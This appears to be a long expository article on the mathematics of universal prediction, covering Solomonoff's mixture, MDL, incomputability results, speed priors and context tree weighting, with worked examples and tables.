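The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. For example, an environment that produces 0s for the first 2⁵⁰ symbols and 1s from then on has low complexity because 2⁵⁰ has a short description. After n zeros, M's probability for a 1 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, so M gives another 0 a high probability just before the switch and makes a large error after more than a quadrillion good predictions. Poland and Hutter add that the errors need not decrease steadily, so the theorem does not imply a rate of convergence such as 1/t. A forecaster who does not know μ also cannot tell how much of the permitted error is still to come.

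The size of the limit also matters. Hutter regards a limit of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰, but not 2⁵⁰⁰. He adds that environments of interest have a reasonable complexity K, but 2^K is not reasonable. This distinction matters for the alternatives to M.

Convergence also requires μ to be computable. Sterkenburg calls this a real assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as Schervish knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." The limit on regret holds even if the data come from an incomputable source, although M's probabilities may then never approach the true ones.

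### Why the shortest program is not enough

In the sum over programs that defines M(x), the largest term comes from the shortest program. It would be simpler to keep only that term. The length of the shortest program whose output begins with x is the monotone complexity of x, written Km(x). Hutter studied the predictor based on

m(x) = 2^(−Km(x))

in which the prediction for symbol a after x is m(xa)/m(x).

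For the toy machine with the constant, alternating and copying programs, the shortest program for 01 is 10, which is also the shortest for 010. The shortest program for 011 has five bits. So after 01, m gives a "probability" of 1 that the next bit is 0 and 1/8 that it is 1. These add up to more than 1, so m is not a semimeasure, and its predictions need rescaling to 8/9 and 1/9. M gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the two nearly agree here.

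m and M also agree closely on whole strings in general. Km(x) exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most about 2 log₂ Km(x), and m dominates every computable measure. Hutter shows that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi were wrong to conclude from results like these that m is good for prediction, because two functions can be close on whole strings and still give very different ratios between one string and the next.

The failure is easiest to see with random data. Program lengths are whole numbers, so m(xa)/m(x) can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If the true probability of a 1 is 3/8, m is off by at least 1/8 at every step, however much data it has. Rescaling changes the possible values to 1/(1 + 2^z) for integer z, such as 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, but the error is then always at least 1/12 if the true probability is 5/12. M does not have this problem because a sum over many programs can come arbitrarily close to any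 probability.

Such errors can lead to bad decisions. Hutter describes a universal machine on which, for most strings ending in 1, the shortest program is one bit longer than for the same string with its last bit changed to 0. On fair coin flips, m then usually gives 0 a rescaled probability of 2/3. Suppose wrongly predicting 0 incurs a loss of 1 and wrongly predicting 1 incurs a loss of 2/3. Always predicting 1 is best, with an average loss of 1/3, but someone who relies on m predicts 0, with an average loss of 1/2.

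In deterministic environments m does converge, but it can take extremely long. Imagine a universal machine with these three-bit programs:

- 000 prints 0s forever.
- Each of the six programs from 001 to 110 prints a different number of 0s, from none to five, and then a 1.
- 111 makes the machine imitate an ordinary universal machine. The calculation below ignores this small contribution.

Let the data be 000… Before the first symbol, there are seven candidate programs and one of them predicts a 1, so M assigns a probability of 1/7 to a 1. The first 0 eliminates that program, and M's probabilities of a 1 at the next five steps are 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. After six 0s, only the constant program is left. M's probabilities for the wrong symbol add up to about 1.6. At each of the six steps, the shortest program that continues with a 1 and the shortest that continues with a 0 both have three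 bits. Since m uses only the shortest program for each continuation, it ties all six times, even though five other programs also predict a 0 at the start.

With 64-bit programs instead of three-bit ones, M's probabilities for the wrong symbol add up to about 44. On a sequence of 0s, the shortest-program method has 2⁶⁴ − 2 ties and makes an error at each one if the ties break the wrong way. This machine is contrived, but a prefix of only 64 bits makes it behave like an ordinary one. Hutter says he does not expect m to fail on sequences that occur in practice, and he thinks mild extra assumptions might be enough to prove it works.

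### Choosing one model from an ensemble

The same question arises for ensembles of probabilistic models, where the minimum description length principle (MDL) is the usual way to choose just one. For each member ν, MDL adds log₂(1/w_ν), the bits needed to describe the member, to −log₂ ν(x), its log loss on the data. It selects the member with the smallest sum, which also has the largest posterior weight in the Bayesian mixture. Poland and Hutter point out that much of machine learning approximates this method. When someone trains a neural network with a penalty to prevent overfitting and then predicts with that network alone, they are in effect searching for the MDL choice within a class of models.

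Poland and Hutter analyse two forms of MDL prediction. Static MDL selects the best member for the data so far and uses its prediction. Dynamic MDL finds the best member separately for each possible next symbol and compares the resulting scores, which is closer to how the mixture works but takes more computation. Their bounds on the expected total squared error require a countable ensemble that has positive starting weights adding to at most 1 and contains the true measure, whose starting weight is w. The symbols need not be independent, the other members may be semimeasures, and ties may be broken in any way.

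| Predictor | Limit on expected total squared error | Limit for w = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled to add up to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,031 |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8,192 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,504 |

For a measure with w = 2^(−100), the mixture's limit is 69, while the limits for MDL are above 10³⁰.

In the proof for rescaled dynamic MDL, dominance contributes ln(1/w), as it does for the mixture, and the rescaling contributes the additional 1/w. The best scores for x0 and x1 may belong to different members, so their sum can exceed the best score for x. Rescaling corrects this, but each correction reduces the probability of the symbol that occurs. A mixture of measures needs no rescaling because its probabilities for x0 and x1 already sum to its probability for x.

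These limits cannot be improved much in general. Poland and Hutter give the example of an ensemble of 1,024 equally weighted deterministic sequences, one constant and the others switching symbol at different times. Like the machine with the 64-bit programs, this ensemble produces a tie at nearly every step. On the constant sequence, rescaled dynamic MDL has a total squared error of about 511, compared with at most 6.9 for the mixture.

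Static MDL can also incur an infinite log loss. Suppose the data are fair coin flips and the ensemble has two equally weighted members, a fair coin and a predictor that always assigns probability 1 to the outcome 0. If the first flip is 0, static MDL selects the second member and assigns probability 0 to a 1 on the next flip. The mixture assigns it probability 1/6, so a 1 there would give a log loss of only 2.6 bits.

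The exponential gap is a worst case, and some instances of it are harmless. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* proves that it can occur even when every member is a simple biased coin. In the example, the true coin is fair and the alternatives have biases that halve from one to the next, so most of them are almost fair. Static MDL's total error grows in proportion to the number of members, but it accumulates over an extremely long time, while the error at each step falls roughly as 1/n. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice. The ensemble of switching sequences is more worrying because its error stays large for about 1/w steps.

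Averaging therefore helps when many members other than the best one agree on what comes next. When one member has nearly all the weight, the mixture and static MDL make nearly the same predictions, but this is not guaranteed to happen early.

### Random sequences on which M does not converge

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. These exceptions might all be obviously atypical, such as a fair coin that always lands on heads. The standard way to make "typical" precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random relative to μ if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm could carry out. Levin showed that this is equivalent to there being some constant such that M(x) is at most that constant times μ(x) for every initial part x of the sequence. On a random sequence, M therefore never gains more than a fixed number of bits over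 μ.

In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik proved that for some universal semimeasures, convergence fails even on a random sequence. Their explicit construction uses a fair coin as μ. The sequence, α, is in a sense the first random one in alphabetical order. At step n, they append a 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and a 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n symbols then never exceeds the coin's, so α is random. A program can approach α from one side as its estimates of M rise. Hutter and Muchnik use these approximations to build a semimeasure that assigns α plenty of probability but whose predictions along α do not converge to one half. They then mix it with M, giving M the smaller share. The mixture is still universal, but its predictions along α also fail to converge to one half.

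M's total loss on α still stays within a constant of the coin's, because dominance limits how much higher it can be and the randomness of α limits how much lower. M's predictions keep moving away from one half, but the gains and losses cancel. This matters little in practice, since fair coin flips produce α with probability zero.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended this result in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proving that no universal mixture converges on all random sequences. But the mixture of all computable measures does, as does a non-universal lower semicomputable mixture that Hutter and Muchnik built from a narrower class. In this respect, including every lower semicomputable semimeasure makes the predictor slightly worse.

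### Predicting only some of the bits

In many problems, only part of the sequence has a pattern. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and perhaps incomputable. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) observe that any child would soon predict the even bits. Image classification has the same structure if the images arrive in no computable order but a simple rule connects each image with its label.

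Solomonoff's theorem does not apply here, because the whole sequence need not come from a computable measure. The regret bound does apply, but it is too weak to ensure that M learns to predict the even bits. One computable predictor gives each odd bit a probability of one half and predicts that the next even bit will match it, so it loses one bit per pair. M's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. But M might have a lower loss on the odd bits because of some regularity in them, and the bound would then allow its loss on the even bits to keep growing.

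Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version of M does learn the pattern. If a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit, sometimes abstains, and is always right when it predicts, the normalised probability of the bits it predicts converges to 1. The proof concerns programs that reproduce the data so far and then contradict the rule. An algorithm can detect the first contradiction and stop the program there, so these programs behave like programs that print a finite string and halt. Along any infinite sequence, the share of M from such halting programs shrinks to zero.

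Without normalisation, M can fail even on the copying pattern, because the missing probability need not shrink. The upper limit on the missing fractions holds only on average over a computable distribution, so individual sequences can exceed it. A simple procedure finds a string after which almost all probability is missing. Given a number n, it tracks the rising estimates of M for both continuations of a string, and whenever one estimate passes 2^(−n), it extends the string by the other symbol. Each extension excludes more than 2^(−n) of M's probability, so the process must stop. When it does, neither continuation has more than 2^(−n), while the string itself has at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which is far more when n is large. Joining such strings together and writing every bit twice gives a sequence that follows the copying pattern but on which M's probability for the correct even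 bit repeatedly falls short of 1 by a fixed amount.

Lattimore and colleagues note that, despite this failure, M's probability for the correct even bit always stays above some positive constant, while its probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible by comparison. Someone who predicts the more probable symbol therefore eventually makes no mistakes on the even bits, whether or not M is normalised. The failure is still the clearest technical argument for normalising, because most other convergence results hold either way. The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence and covers only rules that are certain of the bit they predict. The paper leaves rules that give probabilities as an open problem.

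### The choice of universal machine

All these guarantees depend on K(μ), and so on the universal machine. By the invariance theorem, the complexities on any two universal machines U and V differ by at most a constant c:

|K_U(ν) − K_V(ν)| ≤ c for every ν

Changing the machine therefore changes the limit on total log loss by at most c bits and the limit on total squared error by at most 0.69c. The effect on individual weights is larger. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if the weights add up to 1 on both machines, a member's weight can differ between the machines by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

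The theorem puts no upper limit on c. Suppose V first reads 1,000 input bits. If all of them are 1s, it simulates U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it outputs the rest of the input unchanged. V is universal, but its semimeasure gives M_U a weight of only 2^(−1,000) and gives the rest to a fair coin. On the sequence 0101…, the probability the coin assigns halves with each symbol, so M_U's share becomes noticeable only after about 1,000 symbols. Until then, V's predictions are close to one half, and the squared errors add up to about 500. If V required a million 1s instead of 1,000, learning would be delayed about a thousand times longer. The total error is finite for each of these machines, but no single bound holds for all of them.

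Hutter replies that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. This is plausible for machines people would actually build, but "reasonable" needs a definition. One proposal is to require a short translator to some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Averaging over machines does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a mixture over all universal machines belongs to the same class of predictors as before, so one must choose weights for the machines instead.

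Critics object most strongly to predictions made from little data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of 0s is simpler than some 0s followed by 1s, with a "gruesome" one, on which the reverse is true. Without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another 0 after a run of 0s. For example, a machine might print 00000 and then 1s forever if its first input bit is 0, and imitate U on the rest of the input if it is 1. After five 0s, this machine gives a 1 a probability of more than one half. If the next symbol is in fact 0, the program that prints 1s is ruled out, and the machine predicts exactly as U does from then on. Over the whole sequence, it loses at most 1 bit more than U. This difference is tiny, as the invariance theorem implies, but that doesn't help someone who needs to predict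 only the sixth symbol.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any continuation of a short sequence, some universal machine will predict it. They answer that forecasters seldom start from nothing, and that longer data, including prior knowledge placed in front of the sequence, reduce the machine's influence. In computable environments this is right in the long run, since with probability 1 the predictions of any two universal machines converge to the same true probabilities. Sterkenburg notes that this does not hold for every sequence, because for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. For any two machines fixed in advance, the two values of the sequence's complexity divided by its length still converge to each other.

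A predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. This is not true of agents whose actions affect what they observe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can drastically mislead AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal mixture. If most of the starting weight is on environments where a certain action is punished, the agent may never try that action and so never learn that it goes unpunished.

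## Why the ideal cannot be computed and what finite versions cost

M does nearly as well as every computable predictor, but neither M nor any other predictor with that property is computable. The proof is Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes Carnap's view that a machine could often calculate how probable a prediction is given the observations. Putnam required such a machine to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

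### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence that makes p lose at least 1 bit on every symbol. At each step, we run p on the sequence so far and append whichever of 0 and 1 it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. That symbol has a probability of at most one half under p, so the loss on it is at least 1 bit.

The sequence is still computable, because a program consisting of p and a few extra instructions generates it. A predictor that runs this program gives probability 1 to each symbol that occurs, so its loss is zero. After n symbols, p's regret against that predictor is at least n bits.

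We can try this on the equal mixture of the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 predictors. It first gives a 1 probability 0.5, so we write 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 0.287, so we write 1. After one of each symbol, the probability returns to 0.5, so the steps repeat and produce 0101…, the alternating string that this mixture failed to predict earlier.

Adding the alternating predictor as a fourth member, again with equal weights, solves that problem, but the same procedure produces another sequence that the mixture predicts badly. The mixture now gives probability 0.375 to a 1 as the first symbol, so we write 1, which eliminates the new member. The procedure continues with 0010101…, and the mixture again loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that one can keep adding members in this way,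 but the mixture gets drastically slower and still has unlimited regret against the next predictor of the same kind. That predictor takes only about as long to run as the mixture itself.

### Why approaching M from below is not enough

Putnam's procedure also shows that M is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that if M were computable, we could use the procedure to compute a sequence whose first t symbols have probability at most 2^(−t) under M. This contradicts dominance, which implies that for any computable sequence, the probability M gives to the first t symbols stays above a fixed positive number as t grows.

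A program can approach M from below, but a forecaster needs the ratio M(xa)/M(x). Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach this ratio from below, and Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. If such a program existed, we could run it on 1, 11, 111 and so on until we found a string after which its estimate for another 1 exceeds one half. The search must succeed, because the sequence 111… is computable and M's probability for another 1 converges to 1. The estimates never fall, so the true probability must also exceed one half. We then write down that string of 1s and a 0, search in the same way for a run of 1s to follow the 0, write another 0 after it, and continue forever.

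This produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M gives each of them a probability below one half. M's total loss is therefore infinite, although its regret against the program that prints the sequence must be finite. The contradiction disappears if the estimates can fall, because an estimate above one half then no longer guarantees that the true value is above one half. Estimates of M's predictions can fall because each is the ratio of two rising estimates, which can move in either direction as it converges.

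Leike and Hutter's original proof uses the copying pattern, in which each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it. They consider a predictor that uses M's predictions for the odd symbols and gives probability 1 to a repeat at each even position. If a program could approach M's predictions from below, this predictor would belong to Levin's class, and M's regret against it would be finite. But Lattimore and colleagues showed that M fails to learn the pattern on some sequences. On these sequences the regret grows without limit, so no such program exists.

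Sterkenburg asks how a forecaster would use a limit-computable predictor. Forecasts have deadlines, so she needs a rule for when to stop improving her estimates. If the rule is computable, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule is not computable, she cannot follow it.

Accurate estimates can also take an extremely long time to compute. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that calculating M well enough to build the sequence it fails to predict means waiting for the slowest programs of a given length to halt. This time grows faster than any computable function of the length. The slowest five-state Turing machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and one known six-state machine runs for vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

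M does not dominate every limit-computable rival, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that these waiting times also limit how much such a rival can gain by running longer. Up to a constant, a rival whose program contains no information about the data can beat M by k bits only after running about as long as the slowest k-bit program that halts.

### A mixture of exactly the computable measures

Levin admitted semimeasures because no program can list the computable measures. If M's predictions are only limit-computable anyway, it seems simpler to leave the semimeasures out and mix only the computable measures. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that such a mixture would not be limit-computable. In 2026 Cole Wyeth proved that it can be limit-computable, using an algorithm he worked out with Ebtekar and Hutter.

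The construction goes through all programs and turns each one into a computable measure. It runs the program on a fixed sequence of requests for the probabilities of more and more strings, with increasing accuracy. Each output confines a probability to a small interval. The construction keeps the outputs as long as some measure is consistent with all of them, and it stops permanently at the first inconsistent output. If the program never returns an output for a request, the construction never reaches the next request. At any time, the construction has kept finitely many outputs, and a fixed rule picks one measure consistent with them, putting as much probability as possible on the strings that come first in alphabetical order.

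If the program computes a measure, the intervals shrink onto it, and the construction leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the program produces only finitely many outputs, and the rule turns these into some other computable measure. For example, a program might give a fair coin's probabilities for strings of up to 1,000 symbols and then run forever without further output. Its entry in the list behaves almost exactly like a fair coin for 1,000 symbols and then predicts 0s forever. No algorithm can determine in general which programs will produce no more output, so the list is not computable. But the estimates for each entry converge, and so does their weighted sum with weights such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

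The construction repairs faulty programs instead of removing them, which matters for computability. Leike and Hutter studied the mixture left after removing from M every program that prints only finitely many symbols. For some universal machines, that mixture is not limit-computable, because removing a program requires knowing that it will never print again.

Like M, Wyeth's mixture has finite regret against every computable predictor, and its predictions are limit-computable. It is also a proper measure, so there is no missing probability to interpret or normalise. M still has the advantage that its probabilities for whole strings can be approximated from below and its guarantee covers all of Levin's class. On some incomputable sequences, the regret of Wyeth's mixture relative to M grows without bound.

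These advantages matter little to a forecaster who cares about computable environments. Sterkenburg had already argued that, without a computability requirement, a mixture of computable measures is more straightforward and makes a more natural assumption about the data. Several limit-computable predictors dominate all computable ones and seem to have similar properties, so Ebtekar and colleagues use M for simplicity. M is therefore better seen as the best-studied of several natural ideals.

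### The cost of a simple cut-off

The obvious way to make M computable is to limit both the length of the programs and their running time. Suppose we run every program of up to 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text encoding, for a million steps. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, so this takes about 2.5 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80 billion years, almost six times the age of the universe. In one year, the same computer could run all programs of up to 63 bits for a million steps each, and each further bit would double the time.

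The result would also fail on ordinary random data. M can predict coin flips because it includes programs that list them explicitly, but those programs are longer than the data. The chance that some program of up to 100 bits prints a random series of 200 coin flips is less than one in 2⁹⁹. Once no program matches the data, the cut-off version gives probability zero to whatever comes next. One remedy is to use programs that calculate probabilities instead of printing symbols, because a short program can then describe a fair coin.

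### Levin's allocation of time

Equal time limits are wasteful if short programs carry most of the weight. Levin's method allocates running time by program length, halving a program's share for each additional bit. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ i runs for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Every program's time doubles in the next phase, so nobody has to choose a limit in advance.

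A program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least

ℓ(p) + log₂ t

so one extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. A 30-bit program that needs a million steps finishes in phase 50, which our imaginary computer completes after about a tenth of a second. A 100-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 120, after about 10 trillion years. That is longer than under the simple cut-off, because shorter programs receive more than a million steps and every phase starts again from the beginning.

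Ebtekar and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the programs running and splits the time equally whenever the machine reads a new input bit. It gives rising estimates of M and competes well with every program that is short and fast. The computation it needs, relative to running one such program alone, still grows exponentially with the program's length.

### Speed priors

Levin's method reorders the computation but still approximates M. Jürgen Schmidhuber instead changed the ideal by giving slow programs less weight, in the speed prior he introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. It is based on the postulate that the total prior probability of all strings that no program can compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of the search takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half as much prior probability.

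Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. They propose a variant that counts the length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gets 32 times as much weight under M as a 25-bit program that takes 10. Under S_Kt, the 25-bit program gets about three times as much weight as the 20-bit one because it is faster. Under S_Fast, the 20-bit program again gets more weight, about ten times as much, because the difference in length counts twice.

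| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with a proved loss bound | Deterministic sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | All measures that a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time |
| Time to approximate the prior of any string | Exponential in the string's length | Doubly exponential |
| Time on sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

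(Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.)

For S_Kt, the expected extra log loss over the true measure grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the number of symbols. For M, it stays below a constant. The logarithm comes from dividing by the running time. If a program takes n² steps to print n symbols, the division adds 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits after a million symbols. In deterministic environments, the number of wrong guesses also grows at most logarithmically. In random environments where the loss per step is between 0 and 1, acting on S_Kt's predictions increases the expected total loss by at most on the order of √(n log n) compared with knowing the true measure.

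The same proof fails for S_Fast on random data. For n coin flips, counting the program length twice can add another n bits to the bound, which makes it useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee for random environments, but leave the question open.

The polynomial running time of S_Fast is less practical than it sounds because it includes a factor of about 2^(2ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length in bits of the program p that prints the data. For a 30-bit program, this factor is about 10¹⁸.

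Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time on all strings. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt, the sequence that always takes the less probable symbol would also be computable in polynomial time. S_Kt would then have to make only logarithmically many errors on this sequence, but it would be wrong at every step. An earlier method, which Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, runs in polynomial time, but the user must fix in advance how complex and how slow the environment may be, and the guarantee holds only within those limits.

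### Fast programs whose output is hard to predict

An environment with a time limit can still be hard to predict, even when its program is short. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe and the seed takes 256. After a million output bits, M has lost at most about 2,256 bits plus a constant. An efficient predictor loses close to a million bits, because otherwise it could be used to tell the output from coin flips.

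Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers widely believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) recounts Russell Impagliazzo and Levin's result that one-way functions exist exactly when universal extrapolation, the task of continuing the output of any efficient program, is infeasible. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines this task as a kind of inversion. Given a program's output, an algorithm must find random input bits that could have produced it, choosing each possible input with roughly the right probability. Running the program further from those bits gives a forecast.

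Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey what would be possible if cryptography failed. If an efficient algorithm could distinguish strings that have short, fast programs from strings that have no short program, an efficient predictor could learn the output of every efficient random program from an amount of data roughly proportional to the program's length. The method gives candidate programs most of the history as input and requires them to reproduce only a short recent stretch. A method that requires them to reproduce the whole history can take exponentially long.

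If one-way functions exist, faster hardware and better search cannot make a general predictor efficient, even for environments that can be computed efficiently. Efficient methods need a narrower class of environments. Context tree weighting, for example, can average over an enormous ensemble because it restricts the class in this way.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

A very general computable predictor has to be a long program, even if it has unlimited time to run. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* studies predictors that output a single guess for the next symbol. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. It can use as much computation and data as it needs, and no one has to know when the errors have stopped.

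His theorem is that a computable predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. The proof uses Putnam's construction, in which reversing each of the predictor's guesses gives a sequence that the predictor never learns. A program for this sequence is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, the sequence would have a program of at most n bits, and the predictor would have to learn it. The argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time, provided reversing one bit takes little computation.

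Legg shows that about n bits are also enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from the first one whose output matches the data. Eventually only the programs that print forever can get that far, so the predictor never waits for one that has stalled. Storing h takes a little over n bits, and no general method can calculate h.

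The theorem rules out a short, computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity, but simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always answers 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps for all large n. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with the first one that matches the symbols so far. So the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute, and no practical process would generate them. In the environments people face, running time is a bigger obstacle than the theorem. At n = 100, this short predictor needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for one prediction.

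Legg's second theorem shows that when n is large enough, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even if the system can express such claims. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. This would give a complex predictor a short description, which is a contradiction. Legg puts the limit on n at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

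A predictor can also start out simple and acquire complexity from data. *Glass box learners want to be black box* gives the example of language models, whose training algorithm is fairly simple, although the trained model that makes the predictions is very complex. This is compatible with the theorem because the additional information comes from the training text.

### What every finite version gives up

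Any runnable version of M is a computable predictor, so there are computable sequences that it never learns to predict. Raising the limits on program length and running time lets it learn more sequences, but no finite limit is enough for it to learn them all. Sterkenburg points out that two different finite versions need not converge to the same predictions, even when the data come from a computable measure.

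Putnam's sequence is the least worrying of these failures in practice, because generating it requires running the predictor. Computing even the first symbol would take about 80 billion years for the version with 100-bit programs and a million steps each. Short, fast programs just outside the limits are a more serious problem. For example, a cipher with a random 256-bit key can produce a million symbols in a fraction of a second, but no program of up to 100 bits can contain the key.

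## Ensembles over limited classes that run efficiently

An ensemble that covers only some environments can still have a strong guarantee, and sometimes it also runs fast. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, proves that if a predictor succeeds on every process in a class, then so does some Bayesian mixture of countably many processes from that class. This holds for any class, even one that is uncountable and has no convenient parameters.

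The proof covers a strict and a weaker notion of success. The strict notion requires the predictor's probabilities for all future events, however distant, to converge to the true ones with probability 1. The weaker notion considers only predictions of the next symbol, and requires the expected extra log loss over the true process, divided by the number of symbols, to shrink to zero. A predictor whose total expected extra loss is √n bits after n symbols meets the weaker requirement, even though that total grows without bound.

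No predictor succeeds in the strict sense on the class of all biased coins. Each coin gives probability 1 to the set of sequences with its own long-run share of 1s, and no single predictor can give positive probability to uncountably many sets that don't overlap. A mixture of the coins with rational bias does succeed in the weaker sense. If the true probability of a 1 is 1/√2, or about 0.7071, the coin with bias 0.7 loses about 0.00017 bits per symbol more than the true coin, and other coins in the mixture come closer.

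For the strict notion, the proof uses a predictor ρ that succeeds on the whole class to pick members one at a time. Each process in the class has a set of typical sequences to which ρ gives positive probability. Ryabko picks a process whose set is nearly the most probable under ρ, then one whose set adds nearly as much probability as possible, and so on. Because the total probability under ρ is 1, the additions shrink to zero, and the chosen processes together cover the typical sequences of every process in the class. The choices depend on ρ, so the theorem shows that a mixture exists but does not help someone who has no successful predictor yet.

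Under the weaker notion, whether the mixture predicts well can depend on its starting weights. Suppose member k prints k 0s and then only 1s, and the data are 0s forever. After 1,000 symbols, a mixture with weights proportional to 1/k² has a total log loss of about 11 bits. With weights 2^(−k), the loss is 999 bits and keeps growing by one bit per symbol.

Ryabko's main example is the class of all stationary processes, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. In a Markov process of order k, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. A mixture that includes Markov processes of every order succeeds on all stationary processes in the weaker sense. A practical data compression method averages over a similar class very efficiently.

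### Context tree weighting

The simplest part of this method predicts a coin of unknown bias. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability of another 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

This estimate is exactly the prediction of a Bayesian mixture over all possible biases, with somewhat more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Two counters are therefore enough to compute the prediction of a mixture with infinitely many members. On the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 the estimate loses 5.19 bits in total, while the best bias in hindsight, 0.8, loses 3.61. On any string of n symbols, the regret against the best bias is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits. The regret grows with n because it takes more data to distinguish biases that are closer together.

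Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, extended this to sequences with memory. A context tree sorts the possible pasts by their most recent symbols and uses a separate coin for each group. One tree might use one coin whenever the last symbol was 1, and look one symbol further back whenever it was 0, with one coin for 00 and another for 10. Context tree weighting, or CTW, averages over all trees that look back at most D symbols. It does so with one rule, applied at every context s shorter than D:

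P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

Here KT(s) is the probability that the KT estimate gives to all the symbols that have followed s so far. The first term stops at s and uses a single coin. The second term splits s into the cases where the symbol before it was 0 or 1. At the maximum depth, P(s) is KT(s). For the empty context, P is the mixture's probability for the whole string.

With D = 1 there are only two trees, one with no memory and one that remembers the last symbol. Suppose the string is 010101, preceded by a 1.

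| Symbol | Its probability without memory | Its probability with memory | Weight of the tree with memory | Mixture's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.656 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.795 |
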